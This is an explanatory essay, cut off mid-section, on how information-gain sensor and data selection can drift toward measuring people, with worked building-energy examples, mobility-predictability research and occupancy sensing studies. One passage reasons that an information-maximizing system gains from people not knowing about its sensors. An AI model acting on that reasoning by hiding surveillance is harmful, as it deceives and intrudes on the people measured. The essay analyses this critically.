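# Why information-maximizing measurement systems drift toward instrumenting people

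## How a system decides what to measure next

Many automated systems choose some of the data they use. Software that monitors a building can rank possible sensor locations, and a machine-learning model can select which examples a person should label for it. Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces it from early twentieth-century agricultural trials to sensor networks and the flight paths of aircraft that carry instruments. A common modern rule is to take whichever measurement should reduce uncertainty most. One argument is that a system following this rule will turn to measuring people once it has good models of the physical processes around them. The argument has no established name in the literature, and judging it requires knowing what the rule computes.

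In a made-up office building, software predicts each day's energy use, and the manager can afford one more sensor. The options are a weather station for the roof, a meter for the boiler, and a people counter for the front door. Energy use is the *target*, the quantity the system is meant to predict or control. For simplicity, suppose energy use is either high or low, each on half of all days, and the software reads its sensors in the morning before it predicts.

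### Entropy and information gain

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain a quantity is. For a target Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y and p(y) is the probability of each. With high and low equally likely, the formula gives exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. One yes-or-no answer removes it. If use were high on 90% of days, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "high" would nearly always be right, and if use were high every day it would be zero.

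The *information gain* from a sensor X is the expected fall in that entropy:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the target that remains after a reading. The software has to average over readings simulated from a model because it chooses a sensor before seeing any real ones. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) also calls the expected reduction in uncertainty, H(Y) − H(Y | X), mutual information.

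The weather is cold on half of all days, and on 89% of days use is either high in cold weather or low in mild weather. A weather reading therefore gains 0.50 bits and leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty. The boiler develops a fault one day in ten, whatever the weather, and a fault always makes use high. Detecting a fault therefore removes all the uncertainty, but on the other nine days in ten the odds barely move (44% high, 56% low), so a boiler reading gains only 0.11 bits on average. The people counter reports one of four equally common levels, from empty to full. Heating and lighting in this building run on a timetable regardless of who is in, so the count gains no information about use.

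The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments in this way in 1956. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains that he had in mind situations where the purpose is simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon. Huan and his co-authors note that such criteria were largely intractable half a century ago and that growing computing power has since made them feasible. Expected information gain is now the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences, according to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022).

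### Three criteria that pick three different sensors

Information gain has two common rivals, and in the made-up office all three disagree.

| Sensor | Entropy of its own reading | Information gain about energy use | Value for deciding whether to call an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counter | 2 bits | 0 bits | £0 |
| Weather station | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | £0 |
| Boiler meter | 0.47 bits | 0.11 bits | £80 a day |

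The entropy criterion picks the sensor whose own reading is hardest to predict. Here that is the people counter, which is useless for the target. The criterion comes from a reasonable goal: leaving as little uncertainty as possible about the places without sensors is mathematically equivalent to choosing the set of sensors with the highest joint entropy. In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) showed a practical problem with it, using temperatures from 54 sensors in an Intel laboratory in Berkeley and rainfall data. The most mutually uncertain locations are the farthest apart, so the criterion places sensors at the edges of the room, where half of what each one could reveal lies outside the area of interest. They preferred a criterion from Caselton and Zidek (1984), the information gain about the unmeasured places, which puts sensors in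 the middle and predicted better with fewer of them.

*Value of information* is how much a measurement is expected to improve a decision if it is made before deciding, expressed in the units of the decision's payoff rather than in bits. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, argued for it in 1966. He objected that the information measure depends only on probabilities, so two equally improbable events carry equal information when they happen, even if one is financial ruin and the other is a trivial surprise.

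*Submodularity issues in value-of-information-based sensor placement* (Malings and Pozzi, 2019) defines the value of information as the expected loss from the best action available now, minus the expected loss from the best action after seeing the reading. Suppose an unattended boiler fault wastes £1,000 over the day, and an engineer's visit costs £200 and prevents the waste. Without a meter, the manager does best never to call an engineer, and loses £100 a day on average. With the meter, the manager calls only on fault days and loses an average of £20 a day. The meter is therefore worth £80 a day, minus its running costs. The weather station, which gained over four times as many bits, is worth nothing for this decision because the weather has no bearing on faults. It would be worth something if the manager also had to buy electricity a day ahead.

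*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) identifies the case in which the two approaches agree. Information gain is the right objective when the only action is to state a probability for the quantity of interest, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A system that maximises information gain therefore behaves as if forecasting were its whole job, which isn't true of most systems. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) apply this point to software agents that learn by acting. Such agents need bits only as a means to reward, so a designer has to weigh what it takes to acquire particular bits against the benefit they bring.

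Not everyone uses value of information, partly because someone has to specify the decisions and the losses, and partly because it is hard to compute. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, which traces the problem back to Howard and Lindley, Krause and Guestrin (2009) proved that computing it is intractable in the worst case, even for one of the simplest probabilistic models in common use.

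### Greedy selection and its guarantee

When the budget covers several sensors, the software has to choose a set, and the number of possible sets grows rapidly with the number of sensors. Malings and Pozzi count more than 17 trillion ways to put 10 sensors in 100 places. Designers therefore usually use *greedy selection*, which adds one measurement at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest gain given those already chosen. Choosing the same 10 sensors this way takes about a thousand evaluations.

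In the office, the software first computes the gain from each sensor alone, which is 0.50 bits for the weather station, 0.11 for the boiler meter and 0 for the people counter. It chooses the weather station, then recomputes the gain from each remaining sensor, assuming that the weather is known. The boiler meter now adds 0.22 bits and the people counter still adds nothing, so the software chooses the boiler meter next. It repeats this until the money runs out or no remaining sensor is worth its price. If prices differ, it can rank the sensors by gain per pound instead.

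Nothing so far shows that the result is any good. The reassurance comes from a property called *submodularity*, which means diminishing returns: a measurement adds less the more has already been measured. Formally, a score F is submodular if, for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any sensor s outside both,

F(A ∪ {s}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {s}) − F(B).

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if such a score also starts at zero and never falls when a sensor is added, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size. The guaranteed minimum is higher for small sets, at 75% for two sensors and 70% for three.

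The score that Krause and colleagues used eventually falls as sensors are added, since a building with a sensor in every location has no unmeasured places left to learn about. Their version of the guarantee therefore requires a fine grid of candidate locations, far more than twice the number of sensors, and gives up a small error term. *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (Crowley and Esnaola, 2024) proves the plain guarantee for a related case, where the target is the state of the whole system, which follows a bell-curve distribution, and each sensor adds independent noise of the same size. Greedy selection can do much better than the guaranteed minimum. When Krause and colleagues chose up to five sensors from sixteen locations, its score was never more than 5% below that of the best set.

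The made-up office fails the test of diminishing returns, because the boiler meter gained 0.11 bits alone and 0.22 after the weather station. High use on a mild day nearly always means a fault, so each reading helps to interpret the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a sensor reports only whether two independent coin tosses match. Its report gives no information about either toss alone, but reveals one to anyone who knows the other. Value of information also violates the condition. In Malings and Pozzi's example of buried treasure, the latitude is worth little without the longitude, so a greedy search can pass over both. Even where the 63% figure holds, it applies only to the score the designer chose, which may be the wrong one.

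### The same choice over data

*Active learning* applies this procedure to data instead of sensors. A model with ten thousand unlabelled photographs and a budget for a hundred labels requests the labels that should be most informative. In *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection*, Chen, Ji and Saibaba (2026) relate the two methods, noting that sensor placement often fixes every location before any data arrive, while active learning updates the model after each query, so each answer can change the next query.

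The choice of what to gain information about makes a large difference. The usual score in active learning measures information about the model's internal parameters. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this score ignores which inputs the model will actually receive, so it tends to favour data of little relevance. They instead measured information about the model's predictions and got better performance across a range of datasets and models. Young proves the stricter point that an observation can be as informative as possible about a hidden variable and still be worthless for the target.

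### Uncertainty that measurement can and cannot remove

With both the weather station and the boiler meter installed, 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the office's energy use remain, some of which more measurement may be able to remove. Textbooks distinguish this *reducible* uncertainty from *irreducible* uncertainty, the randomness that measurement cannot remove. A selection rule based on information gain rewards reducing only the first kind, since a measurement that leaves the target as uncertain as before scores zero.

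However, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can sometimes resolve what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise, by tracking variables the simpler one left out. Young shows that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. In his example, a hidden fair coin determines the outcome at one location but has no influence on a second, where all the data are collected. The uncertainty about the first location stays at one bit even after a million more readings from the second, but a single reading from the first removes it. Young therefore divides reducible uncertainty into the part that more of the same data can remove and the part that requires a new source of data. For the office, ten more years of weather records might not reduce the last 0.28 bits, while an instrument missing from the manager's list could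 remove most of them.

### What counts as instrumenting people

*Instrumenting people* here means installing sensors, software or tests whose readings describe what particular people or groups do. The people counter qualifies, unlike the weather station. The boiler meter is a borderline case because its readings describe a machine but could also show when the tenant is in if the building has only one. "Tests" includes anything a machine does to a person to see how they respond.

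In most deployments, a human planner picks the sensors and no algorithm computes information gain. Even in robotics, where the mathematics fits best, *Schur-MI* (Jakkala, O'Kane and Akella, 2026) reports that mutual information remains underused because it is slow to compute, and that practitioners often settle for less informative substitutes that are faster to compute. The argument about drift therefore applies literally to software that ranks measurements by information gain, but only by analogy to a manager who sees an unexplained swing in the energy bill and asks what else to measure. Both might choose the same device, but the manager's real reason could be the budget, a supplier's brochure or a boss.

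## Why people become the most informative thing left to measure

The argument that information-maximizing systems drift toward instrumenting people has five premises. No published work sets them out together; they come from working through what the selection rule does.

1. The system chooses whichever measurement has the largest information gain about its target.
2. The target depends partly on what people do.
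3. The system measures the physical contributors to the target first.
4. Measurement can reduce the uncertainty that comes from people.
5. The objective charges nothing for measuring people.

If all of this is true, each physical measurement reduces the remaining uncertainty, and people account for a growing share of what is left. At some point a sensor that measures people offers the largest information gain, and the system selects it. This can happen without anyone wanting surveillance. However, each premise can fail, and a numerical example is needed to show how much the conclusion depends on each.

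### A building whose energy use has four parts

Suppose a building's energy use varies from day to day because of the weather, the equipment, the occupants and random noise that no available sensor can pick up. These four parts are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent parts add up. The weather contributes 64 units of variance, the equipment 25, the occupants 16 and the noise 1, for a total of 106.

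A perfect weather sensor removes the weather's 64 units and leaves 42. The entropy of a Gaussian quantity with variance V is ½ log₂(2πeV), and the constants cancel in the difference between two such entropies, so

information gain = ½ log₂(variance before / variance after).

For the weather sensor that is ½ log₂(106/42), or 0.67 bits. The same formula gives the rest of the table.

| Already measured | Variance left | Gain from weather sensor | Gain from equipment sensor | Gain from occupancy sensor |
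|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 106 | 0.67 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Weather | 42 | – | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| Weather and equipment | 17 | – | – | 2.04 bits |

Greedy selection picks the weather sensor first, gaining 0.67 bits, then the equipment sensor for 0.65 and the occupancy sensor for 2.04. The occupancy sensor reads the same 16 units in every row, but it adds about seventeen times as much information in the last row as in the first. Each bit gained halves the typical error (the square root of the variance), so the last step cuts that error from 4.1 units to 1.

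None of this depends on the occupants being human. The three sensors add 3.36 bits in total whatever order they are installed in, and the order only determines how much each one adds. If the occupancy sensor went in first and the equipment sensor last, the equipment sensor would add 2.35 bits. The largest gain comes from whatever the system measures last, so the argument needs the premise that the system measures physical quantities first.

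### Counting in bits or in squared error

Forecasters often score themselves by squared error, which values the occupancy sensor equally in every row because the sensor removes 16 units each time, whether at the start, after the weather sensor or at the end. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) explains that information criteria measure only the factor by which the remaining variance shrinks, so halving a tiny variance counts as much as halving a large one. Removing 16 units is therefore a small change when 106 remain, but it eliminates nearly all the variance when 17 remain.

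Both scores rank the three sensors in the same order, but they can lead the manager to stop at different points. Suppose the manager will install any sensor that gains at least half a bit. The occupancy sensor's gain rises from 0.12 bits to 0.35 and then to 2.04 as the other two are installed, so it passes only after both are in place. If the manager instead requires a sensor to remove at least 20 units of squared error, the weather and equipment sensors pass and the occupancy sensor never does, however well the software models everything else. When each unit of squared error costs a fixed amount of money, this second test measures the value of information. At £10 a year per unit, the occupancy sensor is worth £160 a year throughout. It moves up the queue as the sensors ahead of it are installed, but the manager should buy it only if it costs less than £160 a year.

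The two scores can also rank devices differently. Suppose the same manager runs an identical building in another city, with no sensors, and has one sensor left to place. An occupancy sensor in the well-measured building gains 2.04 bits and a weather sensor in the other gains 0.67, so a system that maximizes bits starts measuring people. But the occupancy sensor reduces squared error by 16 units and the weather sensor by 64, so a system that minimizes squared error chooses the weather sensor.

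But some realistic losses grow in proportion to the typical error rather than its square. For example, a manager who buys electricity a day ahead may pay a penalty for every unit over or under. The occupancy sensor cuts the typical error by 0.8 units at the start, 1.4 after the weather sensor and 3.1 at the end. Its value to this manager nearly quadruples, so counting in bits exaggerates the increase but doesn't fully account for it.

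All this gives a designer a reason not to let the system pick the largest information gain, and Smola's evidence supports that. He wanted to run a new language model on a few benchmark tests and predict its scores on the rest, and he compared ways of choosing the few on eleven collections of public results. Criteria derived from prediction error did best. One of them, which judges each benchmark by its best single predictor among those chosen, was never significantly worse than entropy or mutual information and was significantly better in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons. The mutual information in his tests concerned all the unchosen benchmarks rather than a single total, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a building. Still, it suggests that a designer who cares about squared error loses some accuracy by maximising information instead. The objection is weaker where designers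 fall back on information gain because nobody has agreed how much an error matters.

The argument assumes that the objective includes no penalty for measuring people. Every sensor costs money, but hardware prices don't track intrusion, and a counter above a door may well be cheaper than a weather station. A fixed price is also less likely to rule out a sensor as the information gained from it grows. In the example, the system will eventually accept the occupancy sensor at any price below 2.04 bits, including prices that would have ruled it out on the first day. Laws and workplace agreements are a more serious objection, because they can exclude a sensor from the candidates regardless of how much information it would add.

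### Why returns increase here

Greedy selection's guarantee relies on diminishing returns, but returns increase in this example because of how the sensors relate to the target. Suppose the manager instead had three meters, each reading the building's total energy use with an independent error as large as the variation in the total itself. The first meter would add 0.50 bits, the second 0.29 and the third 0.21. The gains shrink because each new meter partly repeats the information from the earlier ones.

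Weather, equipment and occupants are separate causes that add up to the total, and a reading of one repeats nothing about another. What it does is clear away variation that was hiding the others' effects. On the first day, a crowded building says little about energy use because a cold spell could easily swamp the effect of the crowd. Once the software has allowed for the weather and the equipment, a crowded building accounts for almost any excess that is left. For a part with variance v, when everything else not yet measured has variance R, the gain is

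½ log₂(1 + v/R).

R includes the noise. For the occupants, R falls from 90 to 26 to 1, so the gain rises. If the noise had a variance of 16 instead of 1, the occupancy sensor would add only half a bit, even with the weather and the equipment fully measured. The large gain therefore depends on the target being almost completely predictable once the people are measured too.

Losing the guarantee does no harm in this case. A set's score depends only on the total variance it removes, so adding the largest remaining part each time finds the best set of every size. Diminishing returns also reappear once more than one device measures the same cause. A second people counter at the same door would add almost nothing. The example therefore explains why a system would point a first sensor at people better than it explains why the system would add a tenth.

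### Whether physics comes first

Many targets don't depend on people. A telescope whose observations are chosen by information gain will not end up measuring people. The energy use of the earlier office didn't depend on its occupants either, because its heating and lighting ran on a timetable.

The causes are rarely independent. Occupants switch machines on, so a meter on the equipment partly measures the occupants. If half of their 16 units showed up in the equipment readings, an occupancy sensor installed last would add 1.58 bits instead of 2.04. That reduces the incentive to add a dedicated people sensor, but only because the equipment meter already captures some of the same information about people.

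Greedy selection also doesn't have to start with the physical parts. If we swap the variances, so that the occupants contribute 64 units and the weather 16, it measures the people first, gaining 0.67 bits, and the weather last, gaining 2.04. The system measures people in both versions, but it drifts toward them only in the original, because the physical parts are larger there. In practice, physical measurements could also come first because thermometers and meters are already installed, or because installing them requires nobody's consent.

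The physical work may also never be finished. A better weather instrument remains more informative than the occupancy sensor as long as it could remove more than 16 further units, so the occupancy sensor becomes the next choice only after the software has explained three-quarters of the weather's contribution. Imperfect sensors also reduce the information gained by adding the occupancy sensor last. If the weather and equipment sensors each miss a tenth of the variance they should capture, a perfect occupancy sensor adds 0.69 bits at the end. If the occupancy sensor also captures only half of the occupants' contribution, it adds 0.27 bits. That same sensor would have added 0.06 bits at the start, so the gain still increases, but by much less than with perfect sensors.

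### Static on a television

The remaining premise, that measurement can reduce the uncertainty that comes from people, is the hardest to judge. A sceptic could say that people are simply noisy. Suppose the example also included a broken sensor whose output is random, with a variance of 100 and no connection to the building. The entropy criterion would rank it first, as it did the useless people counter in the earlier office. But its information gain would be zero, because the variance of the total is 106 both before and after the reading. If people were like the broken sensor, a system that maximises information gain would have no reason to measure them.

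Researchers who build exploring software call this the noisy-TV problem. They often give a learning agent a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly, hoping it will learn about them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes what goes wrong when the agent finds a television showing static. The picture never becomes predictable, so the agent keeps earning the bonus and stays in front of the screen.

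The same fault appears in a more theoretical line of work. In 2011 Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an idealised agent that has no rewards to pursue and whose whole goal is to explore its world in an optimal way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define two versions. Both hold a set of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability. The entropy-seeking version maximises the entropy of its future observations,

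H(observations).

The information-seeking version maximises the information gain about which hypothesis is true, which works out as

H(observations) − H(observations | true hypothesis).

The subtracted term is the randomness that would remain even for an agent that knew exactly how the world worked. Suppose an agent can either look at a screen that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns each time, or open a door that has a 50% chance of leading to a corridor. Each look at the screen has 8 bits of entropy, while the door has 1 bit and only the first time it is opened, so the entropy-seeking agent watches the screen forever. The information-seeking agent opens the door, because that gives it 1 bit of information, whereas it learns nothing from the screen when every hypothesis gives the patterns the same probabilities.

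*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a small grid world with a source of random signals next to the starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking agent and showed that it does not treat noise as information. Leike and Hutter add that both kinds of agent eventually learn to act optimally in worlds without randomness, so the choice between them matters only where there is noise.

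Real software can rarely compute information gain exactly, and approximations can reward watching the television's static for a while. Hou and colleagues note that separating learnable uncertainty from noise usually takes a great deal of data, so noise tends to dominate the early stages of exploration. Their remedy is to reward learning progress, which they measure with two networks. One predicts what the agent will see next, and the other predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the expected old error minus the new error, on a logarithmic scale. Static produces no improvement, so it brings no reward. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

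In one test, agents drove a simulated car through a landscape where certain actions replaced the true view with random numbers. The learning-progress agent's coverage of the landscape fell from 77% to 67% when this noise was added, while one curiosity-based rival's fell from 91% to 13%. The learning-progress agent was more robust than that rival, but several rivals covered more than it did without noise. In a simpler test with images of digits, the new reward fell to zero after about 150 steps for both random and predictable sequences. An older method designed to filter out noise took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two kinds of sequence different rewards. By analogy, a system that only approximates information gain might spend some time measuring erratic people before its estimate of the information gained from them falls to zero.

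### How predictable people are

Research on human movement offers unusually clear numbers on whether people resemble the static or the door. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) studied three months of phone records from 45,000 people. The records showed the nearest mobile tower whenever someone used a phone. If a typical person had moved at random among the places they visited, their location each hour would have carried about 6 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. Accounting for how often, in what order and for how long people visited each place reduced this to 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two places.

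The researchers then used Fano's inequality, which turns an entropy into a ceiling on the accuracy of any possible prediction method. If S is the entropy, N the number of places and Π the ceiling,

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability Π. An entropy of 0.8 bits over 64 places gives a ceiling of about 93%, and the ceilings for individuals clustered tightly around that figure, whether they usually stayed within ten kilometres or ranged over hundreds. Going by how often people visited each place, and ignoring the order, the ceiling was only about 30%. On these figures most of the uncertainty about where a person will be is reducible, provided that somebody tracks the person for long enough.

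The data were rough. A tower covered about three square kilometres, and a typical user's location was unknown in about 70% of hours, so the researchers had to extrapolate. Later studies lowered the ceiling on predictability. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, which covered 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire, put it at 88%. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, cite another revision to 81–85%, based on considering only the places a person could reach next.

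Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, made a larger correction by separating how long someone will stay from where they will go next, which the original question had mixed. Using location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, at roughly the scale of the original work, they found that guessing "the same place as now" was right 88% of the time, against a ceiling of 96%. For the next place a person moves to, the ceiling was 71%, and a simple model that predicted each person's most frequent next move was right only 40% of the time. Cuttone and colleagues, working with data from the same study, put the next-place ceiling at 68%, partly because 20–25% of moves were to places the person had never been. People visited about 70% of places only once.

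Which figure matters depends on what the system is predicting. A building's energy use depends on who is inside at a given hour, so correct predictions that people will stay where they are count in full, even though they are easy to make. A system that sends taxis to where people will go next is subject to the 70% ceiling, and it also has to deal with people regularly going to new places.

High predictability also supports the argument only in part. A record of people's habits is highly informative while the system is building it, but once the system has the record, a live sensor adds little. If people come and go at fixed times, the system can predict occupancy from the time alone. A live sensor is most useful when habits are a poor guide to today's behaviour but the sensor can detect that behaviour in time to improve the forecast. In the four-part example, the occupants could be as random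 as coin tosses and the sensor would still gain 2.04 bits, because it observes what they actually do. Television static is different because today's picture doesn't help predict tomorrow's, and nothing else depends on it. In a building, people can be unpredictable and still be worth measuring, as long as their behaviour affects the target and a sensor can detect it early enough.

### Habits that change, and people who notice

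In principle, an information-seeking system should run out of things to learn. Leike and Hutter describe an idealised agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores only while the information it expects to gain exceeds a shrinking threshold and pursues reward the rest of the time. In a world that follows one computable rule, the share of steps it spends exploring shrinks toward zero. According to the drift argument, however, human behaviour changes, so old measurements go stale and there is always more to learn.

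The evidence for the reply is mixed. *Statistical Laws of Human Mobility under Large-Scale Behavioral Shock* (Amaduzzi, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, 2026) examined phone locations from over a million Californians before, during and after the first COVID-19 restrictions in 2020. Under the restrictions, people discovered new places more slowly, and the share of visits going to their two most visited places rose from 53% to 62%. After reopening, that share returned to 53%, but other patterns did not simply return to what they had been. A model of movement from January would have needed fresh data in April and again in the summer. But the entropy of people's movements fell during the restrictions, mainly because they visited fewer places, so their habits had changed but they had not become more erratic. The number of users in the data also fell by half when the restrictions began, which may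 account for some of the difference.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study with a similar result, based on phone records from 1.9 million people around the time of the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Nineteen days after the earthquake, the population of Port-au-Prince had fallen by 23%, yet the upper limit on how accurately individuals' movements could be predicted was slightly higher than before. The places people fled to overlapped strongly with where they had spent Christmas and New Year, so old data could partly predict where they would go. New uncertainty about people does arise, but it may do so more slowly and less evenly than the argument requires.

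Physical systems change too, as boilers wear out and the weather shifts from day to day, but people can also respond to being studied. Scientific American's *Being Monitored Motivates Less Electricity Use* reports an experiment in which households received postcards about their participation in a study of electricity use, with no advice or incentive to save. They used 2.7% less, and their consumption rebounded when the study ended. This is an example of the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers' productivity in the 1920s and 1930s. The *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* found some evidence of such effects in most of the 19 studies it covered, but the studies differed too much to estimate confidently how large the effects are or when to expect them.

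A visible sensor is a problem for a system that learns by measuring, because it can change the behaviour that the system's model describes, and the model then needs new data. In the electricity experiment, the researchers also metered a comparison group that received no postcards, and those households carried on as before, so the notice changed behaviour rather than the metering itself. A system that counted only information would therefore have no reason of its own to tell people about its sensors, and where it needed a stable record of their habits, it would do better if they didn't know.

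## Office buildings that count their occupants

*Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control* (Qaisar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for measuring people that is close to the drift argument. Citing earlier reviews, it calls the number of occupants "one of the most influential and one of the most uncertain variables" in controlling a building. Both properties matter for information gain. If each person adds *a* units of energy use and the number of people has variance σ², the occupants contribute a²σ² to the variance of total energy use. This contribution is small if the number of people is predictable or has little effect on energy use.

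### From boilers to occupants

Much past research on building energy use concentrated on physical factors, according to *IEA EBC Annex 53*, a journal article on an International Energy Agency project. The agency calls each project in its collaborative buildings research programme an annex. IEA EBC's *EBC Annex 53 Project Summary Report* lists six factors in a building's energy use. Climate, the building's outer shell and its equipment are physical. The other three involve people: how staff operate and maintain the building, what the occupants do, and the quality of the indoor environment. The report estimates that these human factors can matter at least as much as the physical ones.

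Annex 66, which ran from 2013 to 2018, focused on occupants. It involved more than 100 researchers from 20 countries, according to Berkeley Lab's *Occupant Behavior in Buildings* (2018). *IEA EBC Annex 66* (Yan, Hong and colleagues, 2017) explains that modellers had been using different data and tools to simulate behaviour, so nobody could compare their results. The project's main product was a shared framework for collecting data on occupants and modelling their behaviour.

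Its successor, Annex 79, looked at how designers and building managers could use this knowledge. In the final report, *Occupant-Centric Building Design and Operation (Annex 79)*, Wagner and O'Brien (2024) conclude that occupants' expectations about indoor conditions influence how they use a building, and so its energy performance. They rank occupants among the greatest influences on energy use, depending on the type of building and how automated it is.

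Wagner and O'Brien suggest that occupants received little attention for so long because they are much more complex and uncertain than walls or boilers. This supports the premise that physical measurement comes first, but the reason seems to be that occupants were difficult to study, whereas in the numerical example the weather came first because it contributed most. The difficulty of studying occupants would not have made an information-maximising system measure them later, provided that it had a usable sensor.

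### How much depends on the occupants

The usual case for studying occupants starts from the energy performance gap, the difference between a building's expected and actual energy use. Mahdavi, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Occupants in Buildings’ Energy Performance Gap*, found a median gap of 30% in studies of homes and 14% in studies of other buildings. Most buildings used more than expected, though some used less.

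One way to isolate occupants' effect on energy use is to compare identical buildings. Berkeley Lab cites Andersen's 2012 study of 290 identical dwellings for the estimate that occupants can raise or lower a home's energy use by a factor of up to three. For single-person offices, it cites a simulation by Hong and Lin in which behaviour increased energy use by up to 80% or reduced it by up to 50%.

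A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to a simulation and records how much the result changes. *Effects of occupant behavior on the energy performance of dwellings* (Harputlugil and Bedir, 2016) describes one that Ioannou and Itard ran in 2015 on a Dutch home, modelled with good and poor insulation and several heating systems. The windows, the walls and the direction the house faced mattered most when they varied only the building's physical properties. When they also varied behaviour, the thermostat setting dominated heating use and the physical properties had very little effect.

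These effects are large, but the drift argument requires the energy use of a single building to vary in ways that the measuring system can't yet predict. The study of identical dwellings instead compares households with one another. A family that always keeps its home at 23°C uses a lot of energy, but its past bills already show this. The Dutch result doesn't strongly support counting people either, because the thermostat can record its own setting. That result also depends on how widely the researchers chose to vary each input.

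According to a common narrative in the field that Mahdavi and colleagues describe, the occupants' relative role grows as designers improve buildings' walls and equipment, until occupants become the main cause of the gap. This is nearly the drift argument, except that insulation shrinks the effect of the weather, while a weather sensor accounts for it. Either way, measuring the occupants gains more bits, but it doesn't necessarily save more energy, since a well-insulated building also loses less heat while empty.

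The reviewers examined 144 articles and concluded that the evidence didn't support blaming occupants for most of the gap. Over 70% of the articles named an occupant-related cause, but only about 40% had measurements or observations of both energy use and behaviour, and only 14% had detailed sensor data on behaviour. In 44% of the 46 studies whose reasoning the reviewers examined more closely, the researchers had assumed the cause rather than identified it. Other explanations included unrealistic modelling assumptions, construction that departed from the plans, and badly installed equipment. The reviewers also considered whether the gap is proportionally larger in efficient buildings, as one would expect from the narrative, but the studies didn't include enough information to tell.

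The review accepts that occupants affect energy use and doesn't give a lower estimate of their contribution. The doubts it raises come from within the field, since Mahdavi had co-written the overview of Annex 66 and the review drew on discussions within Annex 79.

Some of the human influence also comes from people an occupancy sensor would miss. Wagner and O'Brien note that the operators of large buildings can affect energy use orders of magnitude more than any individual occupant. They set schedules for whole buildings and override automatic controls when people complain. To learn about the operators' influence, a system would need a log of their commands, and a count of everyone else would help little.

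### From motion detectors to cameras

Annex 79 sorts the data that a building's controls can use into three levels of detail: whether anyone is present, how many people there are, and what they are doing. More direct sensors can supply more of this detail, and they usually also reveal more about individuals.

The passive infrared detector, the ordinary motion sensor on an office ceiling, responds to warm things that move. Building controls use its signal to determine when to switch off the lights or let the temperature drift, but it doesn't count people, and it can register a room as empty when someone is sitting still. It reveals little about any one person in a shared office, but in a private office it records when the occupant arrives, leaves and goes to lunch. Wagner and O'Brien list covering the sensor as one way people dissatisfied with automation interfere with it.

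Carbon dioxide sensors give a rough headcount because people exhale the gas. They suit ventilation control particularly well, since the concentration also indicates how stale the air is. The reading can lag 10 to 20 minutes behind a change in occupancy, and it depends on the airflow and on how active people are. The sensor can't tell one person from another, but that gives little privacy in an office used by only one person.

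Wi-Fi equipment can count the phones and laptops connected to it and estimate where they are. Some people carry two devices and others none, so the software has to estimate the number of people from the number of devices. The network must also distinguish the devices from one another, so its logs can show where a particular phone was throughout the day, and a staff login can link that phone to a name. Storing only a total for each floor removes most of this detail.

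Cameras directly record whether people are present, how many there are and what they are doing. Ordinary video also shows faces, computer screens and who is talking to whom. Qaisar and colleagues point out that many commercial buildings already have surveillance cameras, which makes video a convenient choice regardless of how much information it adds.

Once the software has the number of people in each room and the equipment they are using, their identities add nothing to its prediction of energy use. Recognising faces therefore neither raises nor lowers a camera's information gain. A system that selects sensors only by information gain would rank a camera and an equally accurate anonymous counter the same, and it would choose the camera if the camera counted even slightly better. Some designs distort occupancy data to hide individuals, but maximizing information gain provides no reason to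 adopt one.

### The Tsinghua experiment

Qaisar and colleagues tested video in an open-plan laboratory for doctoral students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A fixed camera recorded 1,188 short clips on five days in October and November. The researchers extracted 20,722 frames and counted the visible people in each by hand to check the software's answers.

All the methods began with YOLOv8, a program that finds people in an image and draws a box around each. The simplest method counted the boxes, which can miss someone hidden behind a monitor or another person. Two others, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, were meant to steady the count by following each person from frame to frame, which DeepSORT does partly by appearance.

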